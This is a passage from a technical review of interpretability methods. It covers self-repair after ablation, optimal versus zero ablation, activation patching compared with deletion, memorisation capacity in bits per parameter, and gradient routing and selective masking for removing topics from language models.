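In self-repair, later parts of a network partly compensate for a removed part. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) described this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model. The researchers gave the model prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output from another prompt.

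In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the model's original top answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower that answer's score, lowered it less after the replacement. For the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. An earlier team had suspected that networks learn to compensate because of dropout, but this model was trained without it.

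Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that several model families also compensate for the removal of single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score, but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. The amount of compensation varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed. Possibly 30% of the compensation came from layer normalisation, because removing a head often shrinks the residual stream and normalisation then enlarges what remains.

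Self-repair can make an important part look almost useless. GPT-2 has three heads that help it choose the right name in sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing all three reduces the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

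To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measured each head's effect before and after removing the three main heads, then ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. A known backup ranked above another head in 94% of pairs, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network. They also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, in the damage caused by removing them, and in how much their removal changed the output. When they removed these sets instead, the backups ranked higher in only about 40% of pairs. A random deletion can therefore do as much damage as a targeted one without revealing the backups.

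The word "repair" suggests that the network reacts to damage. In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argued that it does not. In their account, some parts oppose the answer all the time, in proportion to a signal from an earlier part, and removing the signal also removes the opposition. They describe a later part's contribution with a straight line:

```
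contribution = own + γ · λ
```

Here λ is the strength of the earlier signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is neutral and −1 when it is reversed. *Own* and γ are constants for each part. If *own* is 1 and γ is −3, the part contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 when the signal is neutral. This rise of 3 looks like a repair, but the part follows the same rule in both cases.

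Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. They varied the signal from the one or two neurons that carried just over half of the verdict. Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the signal. This proportion may not hold for other units, because they chose ones that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier estimate of 30%, because removing a head often shrinks the stream, while reversing a signal may not.

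The same formula can describe a backup that appears inactive. If *own* is 2 and γ is −2, the backup contributes 0 in the intact model and 2 once the signal is neutral.

These four studies changed selected parts of the network rather than deleting weights at random, and they left the weights of the backups undamaged. Random deletion damages the backups too, which probably weakens the compensation. Self-repair might still lengthen the plateau of a sensitivity curve. After a targeted deletion, unchanged recall shows only that the remaining parts are sufficient for recall.

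### From measured pattern to conclusion

| Measured pattern | Permitted conclusion | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| The free answer is wrong, but the right one ranks near the top or beats plausible options | The answer is outranked | Whether the information comes from the weights or the prompt |
| The network does no better than guessing in any format | These tests cannot retrieve the fact | Whether it is erased or unreached |
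| Recall returns after a repair with no access to the tested facts | At least the recovered facts survived | What happened to the others |
| Recall returns after retraining on the tested facts | The network can learn them | Whether any had survived |
| The reply is repetitive or never ends | The network failed to produce a usable answer | Whether it has the knowledge |
| An internal feature has a close match after deletion | A similar direction is still present | Whether the network uses it to recall the fact |
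| Recall is unchanged after a part is removed | The remaining parts are sufficient | How much the part contributed before |

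## Which tests can locate knowledge or measure capacity?

To measure how many facts a network can store, a researcher should train networks of several sizes on the same facts and find the smallest that learns them all. Locating a fact is harder. The researcher needs to replace the values in the suspected part of the network with something less disruptive than zeros, and to check that the method works on networks where the fact's location is already known. Random deletion can be an extra check in both kinds of study.

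### A damaged network is not a smaller one

Suppose a network should multiply its input by 6. It has two weights of 3, multiplies the input by each, and adds the results. If a researcher deletes one weight, the network multiplies by 3 and every answer is wrong. A network trained with only one weight would learn the value 6 and make no errors. Both networks have one working weight, so the damaged network's failure doesn't show how much one weight can do.

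A network with 20% of its weights set to zero differs from one trained at 80% of the size. Its remaining weights have values that suited the complete network, whereas the smaller network's weights would have been trained to work without the missing ones. The damaged network also keeps its full width, with zeros in every matrix, while the smaller one has narrower matrices with no weights removed.

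Niu's dense network shows what a fair comparison would require. Reducing its stream from 768 entries to 708, while keeping all 12 layers, would remove 15% of the block weights. Niu's deletion of 12.8 million weights removed the same share and left mean recall at 37.2%. The narrower network, trained from the start on the same data, would show how much of that loss comes from having fewer weights. (Removing layers instead would also reduce the number of steps in the calculation, which matters for two-hop questions.)

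An option that takes less compute is to keep the mask, hold the deleted weights at zero, and retrain the others on all the facts. This is poor evidence that facts survived deletion, because the network can relearn them, but a capacity test only needs to show that the remaining weights can hold them. If recall returns to 100%, those weights had enough room. If it doesn't, they may still have had enough room but started retraining from a poor initial state, so the test gives only a minimum for the capacity.

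### Bits per parameter

Researchers usually measure capacity in bits. A fact with 2,000 equally likely answers takes log₂ 2,000, or about 10.97 bits, so Niu's 40,000 facts contain about 439,000 bits.

In October 2026, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, searched for the smallest transformer that could memorise a given set of random facts. Each fact linked an entity and one of three relations to another entity. The networks had a single layer, and the researchers narrowed the stream until training could no longer reach 100% recall. They did this for 11 sets, from 45 to 49,920 facts, and fitted a curve to the results:

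```
smallest width = 2.756 · ln(number of facts + 80.6) − 10.09
```

They conclude that capacity grows exponentially with width. For the largest set, a width of 19 was enough, which gives the layer only 4,617 weights. But the facts contain about 700,000 bits, or 152 per weight, far more than a 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must be elsewhere. Every entity has its own row of 19 numbers in the vocabulary matrix, which contains 99% of all the parameters. Counting every parameter, Basareh and colleagues found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter in the six largest sets, with signs that the figure had levelled off. The total number of parameters therefore still grows roughly in line with the amount of information.

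Another experiment in the same paper shows that about the same density holds when the parameters are in the layer instead. The number of facts stayed at 9,216 while the number of entities changed. The last two columns follow from the reported widths, again assuming one layer.

| Entities | Relations | Smallest width | Share of parameters in the layer | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,216 | 1 | 6 | 1% | 2.2 |
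| 96 | 96 | 45 | 74% | 1.8 |

Earlier estimates are similar or somewhat higher. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. They used random data so that a model could not save space by learning general patterns. Allen-Zhu and Li had estimated about 2 bits per parameter from invented biographies. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two figures into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

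The biography method gives partial credit for facts that a network has almost learned, so it doesn't require perfect recall. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) applied the method to networks that reuse their layers. Each invented person in that paper has about 47.6 bits of attributes besides the name, so a network that stores 2 bits per parameter would need about 24 million parameters for a million people.

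All these figures depend on how often the networks saw each fact during training. Basareh and colleagues report that Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100. The same is true of a well-known estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that memorising all of Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters. That estimate assumes 100 passes through the data, but recall was still improving at up to 1,000 passes in their own tests.

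Training settings matter as much. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the layer had to grow faster than the number of facts. The exponential relationship with width appeared only after they tuned other settings too, separately for each size. Adding layers at a fixed width gave diminishing gains, but deeper networks used more of the training allowance before they succeeded, so longer training might have raised their capacity. Measured capacity therefore depends on the training procedure, and a better procedure could give a higher result.

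### How small would Niu's network have to be?

At 2 bits per parameter, 439,000 bits would fit into about 220,000 parameters. Niu's dense network may also have memorised the answers to nearly half a million two-hop training questions. If it stored each answer as a separate fact, the total would be about 5.7 million bits, or 2.8 million parameters. After the largest deletion, the network still had 25 times that many block weights.

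This strengthens the earlier evidence that the network did not reach its capacity. Niu's training procedure may have stored facts less densely than Basareh's, but it would have to be much less efficient to close that gap. The narrower network with 708 entries would probably learn everything, in which case nearly all of the drop would be attributed to the damage.

Finding the real limit would require much smaller networks. With a width of 32, a 12-layer network and its vocabulary matrix would have about 218,000 weights, which is close to the estimated minimum for the single facts alone. A researcher could train networks with widths from 24 to 128 and look for the width at which recall begins to fall.

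### What should replace a deleted part?

The usual way to locate knowledge is to disable one part of the network and measure the loss. Setting a part's output to zero disables it, but if the part never normally produces zero, later layers receive an input unlike anything in their training and can fail for that reason alone.

A small example shows the difference between the two effects. Suppose a neuron outputs 4 for half of the prompts and 6 for the other half, and the next layer subtracts 5, which gives −1 or +1. The table shows what happens when a researcher replaces the neuron's output.

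| Replacement | Value used | Next layer's result | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5 | 26 |
| Resample (the output for a random other prompt) | 4 or 6 | −1 or +1, right half the time | 2 |
| Mean (the average over many prompts) | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Optimal (the constant with the lowest error) | 5 | 0 | 1 |

All four replacements remove the same information, which is everything the neuron conveys about the prompt. Without that information, the error is at least 1. The other 25 units of error after zeroing come from the strange value of −5.

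The mean isn't always the best constant to substitute for a neuron's output. If a neuron outputs 4 on half the prompts and 6 on the other half, and the next layer squares the difference from 5, the result is 1 for every prompt, so the neuron conveys nothing that matters. Replacing its output with the mean, 5, would change the result to 0 and make the neuron look important. The optimal constant is 4 or 6, since either causes no error.

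Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose the optimal constant as the standard measure. They call the loss of information "deletion" and the misleading effect of the replacement "spoofing". For a part *A* of the network, they define the constant as:

```
a* = the value a that minimises the average loss
     when A outputs a for every prompt
```

The loss is the difference between the altered network's predictions and the original ones. No replacement that ignores the prompt can have a lower average loss than the best constant, *a**, because a randomly chosen value's average loss is the average over the constants it might take. There is no formula for *a**, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, the same kind of step-by-step method used to train networks.

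Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on GPT-2 with the task described earlier, in which the model must choose the correct name from two. For the median attention head or MLP, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zeroing, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under the mean. By this measure, about nine tenths of a typical part's apparent importance under zeroing came from the replacement value. Li and Janson also compared each method's ranking of the parts with that of a more careful method, which substitutes the activation from a similar prompt with other names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation and 0.590 for zeroing.

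If most of the right answers are the same word, a fitted constant could favour that word and make the missing part look unnecessary. Testing the constant on prompts that were not used to fit it does not remove this problem if both sets of prompts have the same bias, so the answers need to vary.

Randomly deleting single weights can also push outputs outside their usual range. A researcher could test for this by adding one constant vector to each damaged layer's output to restore its average over ordinary prompts. If recall then returned across facts with different answers, it would have to come from information that survived the deletion, as with the fixed-vector repair described earlier.

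### Where a fact passes through

Li and Janson also applied their method to causal tracing, which earlier researchers developed to find the parts of a model involved in recalling a fact. The model receives a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", with the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" corrupted. The researcher then restores one part's original output and measures how much of the right answer's lost probability returns.

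The original method corrupts the subject with random noise, while Li and Janson replaced it with a fitted constant. GPT-2-XL assigned the right answer an average probability of 30.6% when intact, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant, so the noise had not removed all information about the subject.

Recovery was more concentrated in particular layers with the constant than with noise. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last word recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

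A sharper picture doesn't necessarily show where the fact is stored. Restoring a part shows that the information passes through it, so these late attention layers may only pass along an answer retrieved in other layers. We also can't check the result against an independent record of where GPT-2-XL stores the fact, because none exists.

### When copying and deleting disagree

Activation patching copies a part's output from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Researchers often treat it and deletion as two ways of measuring the same importance. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows that they measure different quantities. In his simplified model, each part adds a number to a score, and the sign of the score determines the answer:

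```
patching a part changes the score by   (its value on the other prompt) − (its value on this one)
deleting a part changes the score by   − (its value on this prompt)
```

One of his examples, with two parts, works like this:

| Run | Part 1 | Part 2 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Prompt B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | No |
| Prompt B, part 1 copied from A | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
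| Prompt B, part 1 deleted | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | No |

Copying either part changes the answer to prompt B, but deleting either one does not. A researcher would call each part decisive if they used only patching, and dispensable if they used only deletion.

Deletion can also change an answer when patching does not. Suppose part 1 contributes −3 to both prompts, while part 2 contributes 4 to prompt A and 2 to prompt B. The scores are 1 and −1. Copying part 1 from one prompt to the other changes nothing, because its value is the same in both, but deleting it from prompt B raises the score to 2 and reverses the answer. Patching between two questions may similarly miss calculations that every question needs, while random deletion damages them for both.

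Khemais also tested small transformers on an artificial task in which the network reads a list of keys and their values, then has to give the value of one key. Some questions show that key itself, and others show a different key that stands for it under a fixed code. Patching one MLP's output changed the answer in 85% of cases. When the weights that feed that output were edited to remove the directions that carried the difference, the network still answered 57% of the coded questions correctly. Nearly all its wrong answers were the value of the key shown, as if it had ignored the code. It could still look up values, so the edit had removed the decoding step without erasing the right value.

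In another of Khemais's networks, removing the relevant direction from one attention head made the network treat 93% of the plain keys as coded, while it still answered 96% of the coded questions correctly. When he also removed directions from the MLP in the same layer, the pattern reversed, and the network answered 99.7% of the plain questions correctly but treated 97.7% of the coded keys as plain. These results look like a double dissociation, although the second lesion includes the first. The reversal occurred in only one of five networks, but it shows that more damage doesn't always make the same problem worse.

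The formulas are exact only if removing one part leaves the others unchanged. This assumption fails when the network self-repairs or when an MLP takes a deleted head's output as input. Khemais found that the model's predictions became less accurate as such interactions grew. Reporting both patching and deletion is therefore safer than treating either as a check on the other.

### Planting facts in known places

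None of these methods comes with a known correct answer to check its results against. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, created one by writing a new piece of information into a small, chosen set of a model's weights. They then tested whether each of several localization methods could find those weights. Their code covers GPT-2, GPT-2-XL and two Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

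In such a test, random selection is a fair baseline with a known expected score. GPT-2 has 36,864 MLP neurons. If a researcher plants a fact in 37 of them and a method selects 37 neurons, a random selection of the same size would include about 0.04 planted neurons on average. A method that finds 20 is clearly doing better than chance.

A second benchmark in the same study uses text that the models memorised during ordinary training. No one knows where the models store this text, so Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons that each method selected and measured how much of the passage the model forgot. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) reports that switching off these neurons often affected other memorised passages too. The methods could therefore find neurons that contributed to a passage, but not neurons specific to it.

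The planted facts make the first test easier to score but less realistic. Ordinary training may spread a fact over many layers, whereas the researcher puts a planted fact in a compact place. A method that can't find planted facts is hard to trust on natural ones, but a method that finds them may still miss facts learned through ordinary training.

### Training a network so that deletion has a meaning

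A researcher can also decide during training where a network will store a topic. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in the weight would affect the loss. If the researcher blocks the gradients for some weights whenever the text concerns a certain topic, that text can change only the other weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (*Gradient Routing*, 2024) used this method to confine a topic to designated weights, which they deleted after training.

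Their largest test used a model with 700 million parameters and a list of 20 virology words, such as "virus" and "vaccine". They directed what the model learned from these words to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers, and then deleted those neurons. To repair the general damage, they trained the model briefly on ordinary web text. To see how easily the knowledge came back, they then retrained the model for 20 steps on two passages about the removed topic and recorded the lowest loss it reached.

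| Text | Rise in loss after deletion | Rise in loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Biology related to the removed topic | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| The same, ignoring the 20 words | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

Immediately after the deletion, the model's perplexity was seven times higher on ordinary text and about five times higher on biology, the removed topic. These results alone gave no evidence of selective removal. The rest of the network had probably come to rely on the designated neurons, because they had remained active for all text during training.

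The difference became clear after the repair, when perplexity was 3% above its original level on ordinary text and 20% above it on the biology text. The second row also shows that the model had lost more than its ability to predict the 20 words. But the repair also removed most of the initial rise on the biology text, which suggests that much of that rise came from general damage.

Gradient routing also worked when Cloud and colleagues labelled only some of the relevant text. They tried to remove stories about forests and trees from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. With incomplete labels, gradient routing removed more than excluding the labelled stories from training did, but it also made the model worse at the other stories. Cloud and colleagues suggest that once the designated neurons handle a topic, they also respond to unlabelled text about it, which leaves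 the other weights with less to learn. They call this absorption.

Selective gradient masking changes the training to reduce the general damage. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, divided the training text into three groups:

| Text | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Labelled as the topic | Only the designated weights change |
| Labelled as other topics | The designated weights are zero, and the rest learn to work without them |
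| Unlabelled | All the weights work and change normally |

The middle row is the important addition because its network is trained throughout to work without the designated weights, so deleting them at the end does not create a new condition. An ordinary dense network has not been trained to work with a random mask.

Researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, then removed Spanish by deleting weights. To measure how much Spanish had leaked into the remaining weights, they had left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled during training. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as a normally trained model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled exposure had leaked. Among models with 8 to 64 million parameters, larger ones leaked less.

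The second experiment used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. The topic was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The designated part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. The model's final loss on biology was higher than that of two comparison models, one trained without the biology articles and one trained without those or the articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Its loss on general topics was slightly higher than that of a model trained on all the articles, a difference equivalent to about 5% of the training computation.

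Shilov and colleagues then trained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the model trained on all the data. They included a model treated with RMU, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal vectors for the unwanted topic.

| How the researchers removed biology | Steps to relearn it | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
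| Left out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Left out biology and related topics | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking, then deletion | 350 | 92 million |

Relearning is useful evidence here because a model that has never read the biology articles provides a baseline for learning from scratch. The RMU model recovered more than six times as fast, so much of its knowledge must have survived. The model with deleted weights took as long as the baselines, as we would expect if little knowledge was left. Its poorer general performance may also have slowed it down, and an equally undertrained model recovered at a similar rate in the later stages.

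Both methods use small models, and the results mostly report loss rather than answers to biology questions. The researchers chose where to store the topic, so the results don't show where an ordinary network stores it. But these networks could be used to test localization methods. A method said to find biology in ordinary networks should be able to find it in a network where Shilov and colleagues put it, and this would be a more natural test than finding a fact written directly into the weights.

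### A protocol that includes random deletion

A researcher who still wants random deletion as one of several checks could proceed as follows.

1. **Choose the claim first.** Write down whether the study concerns tolerance of damage, capacity or location, and which results would count against the claim.
2. **Measure tolerance.** Delete increasing shares of weights at random in at least five separately trained checkpoints. State the pool and the unit, and plot every mask. Record the right answer's lead over its rivals as well as recall.
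3. **Measure capacity separately.** Train narrower networks on the same facts, tune each size separately, and continue until recall stops improving. Count all the parameters, including the vocabulary matrix. For a network like Niu's, include one with the same number of weights as the damaged network and several that are far smaller.
4. **Test a suspected location gently.** Choose the site using one set of questions and test it on another. Replace its output with the mean or a fitted constant, and report patching results beside the deletion results.
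5. **Match the random controls.** Draw at least 99 random sets that resemble the chosen one in number, layer and size of disturbance, and treat them in the same way. Include an unrelated task that is equally easy to damage.
6. **Try the method where the answer is known.** Plant facts in chosen weights, or confine a topic to them during training, and check that the method finds the right place. Report how often random selection would have found it.
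7. **Look for survivors.** Repair the damaged network without using the tested facts. If the study also retrains on those facts, compare the speed of relearning with that of a network that never saw them.

A study that claims only that a network tolerates parameter deletion can stop after the second step. A study that claims to show where knowledge is stored needs steps 4 to 7, and it also needs the capacity test if it claims that the location holds a certain amount of knowledge.
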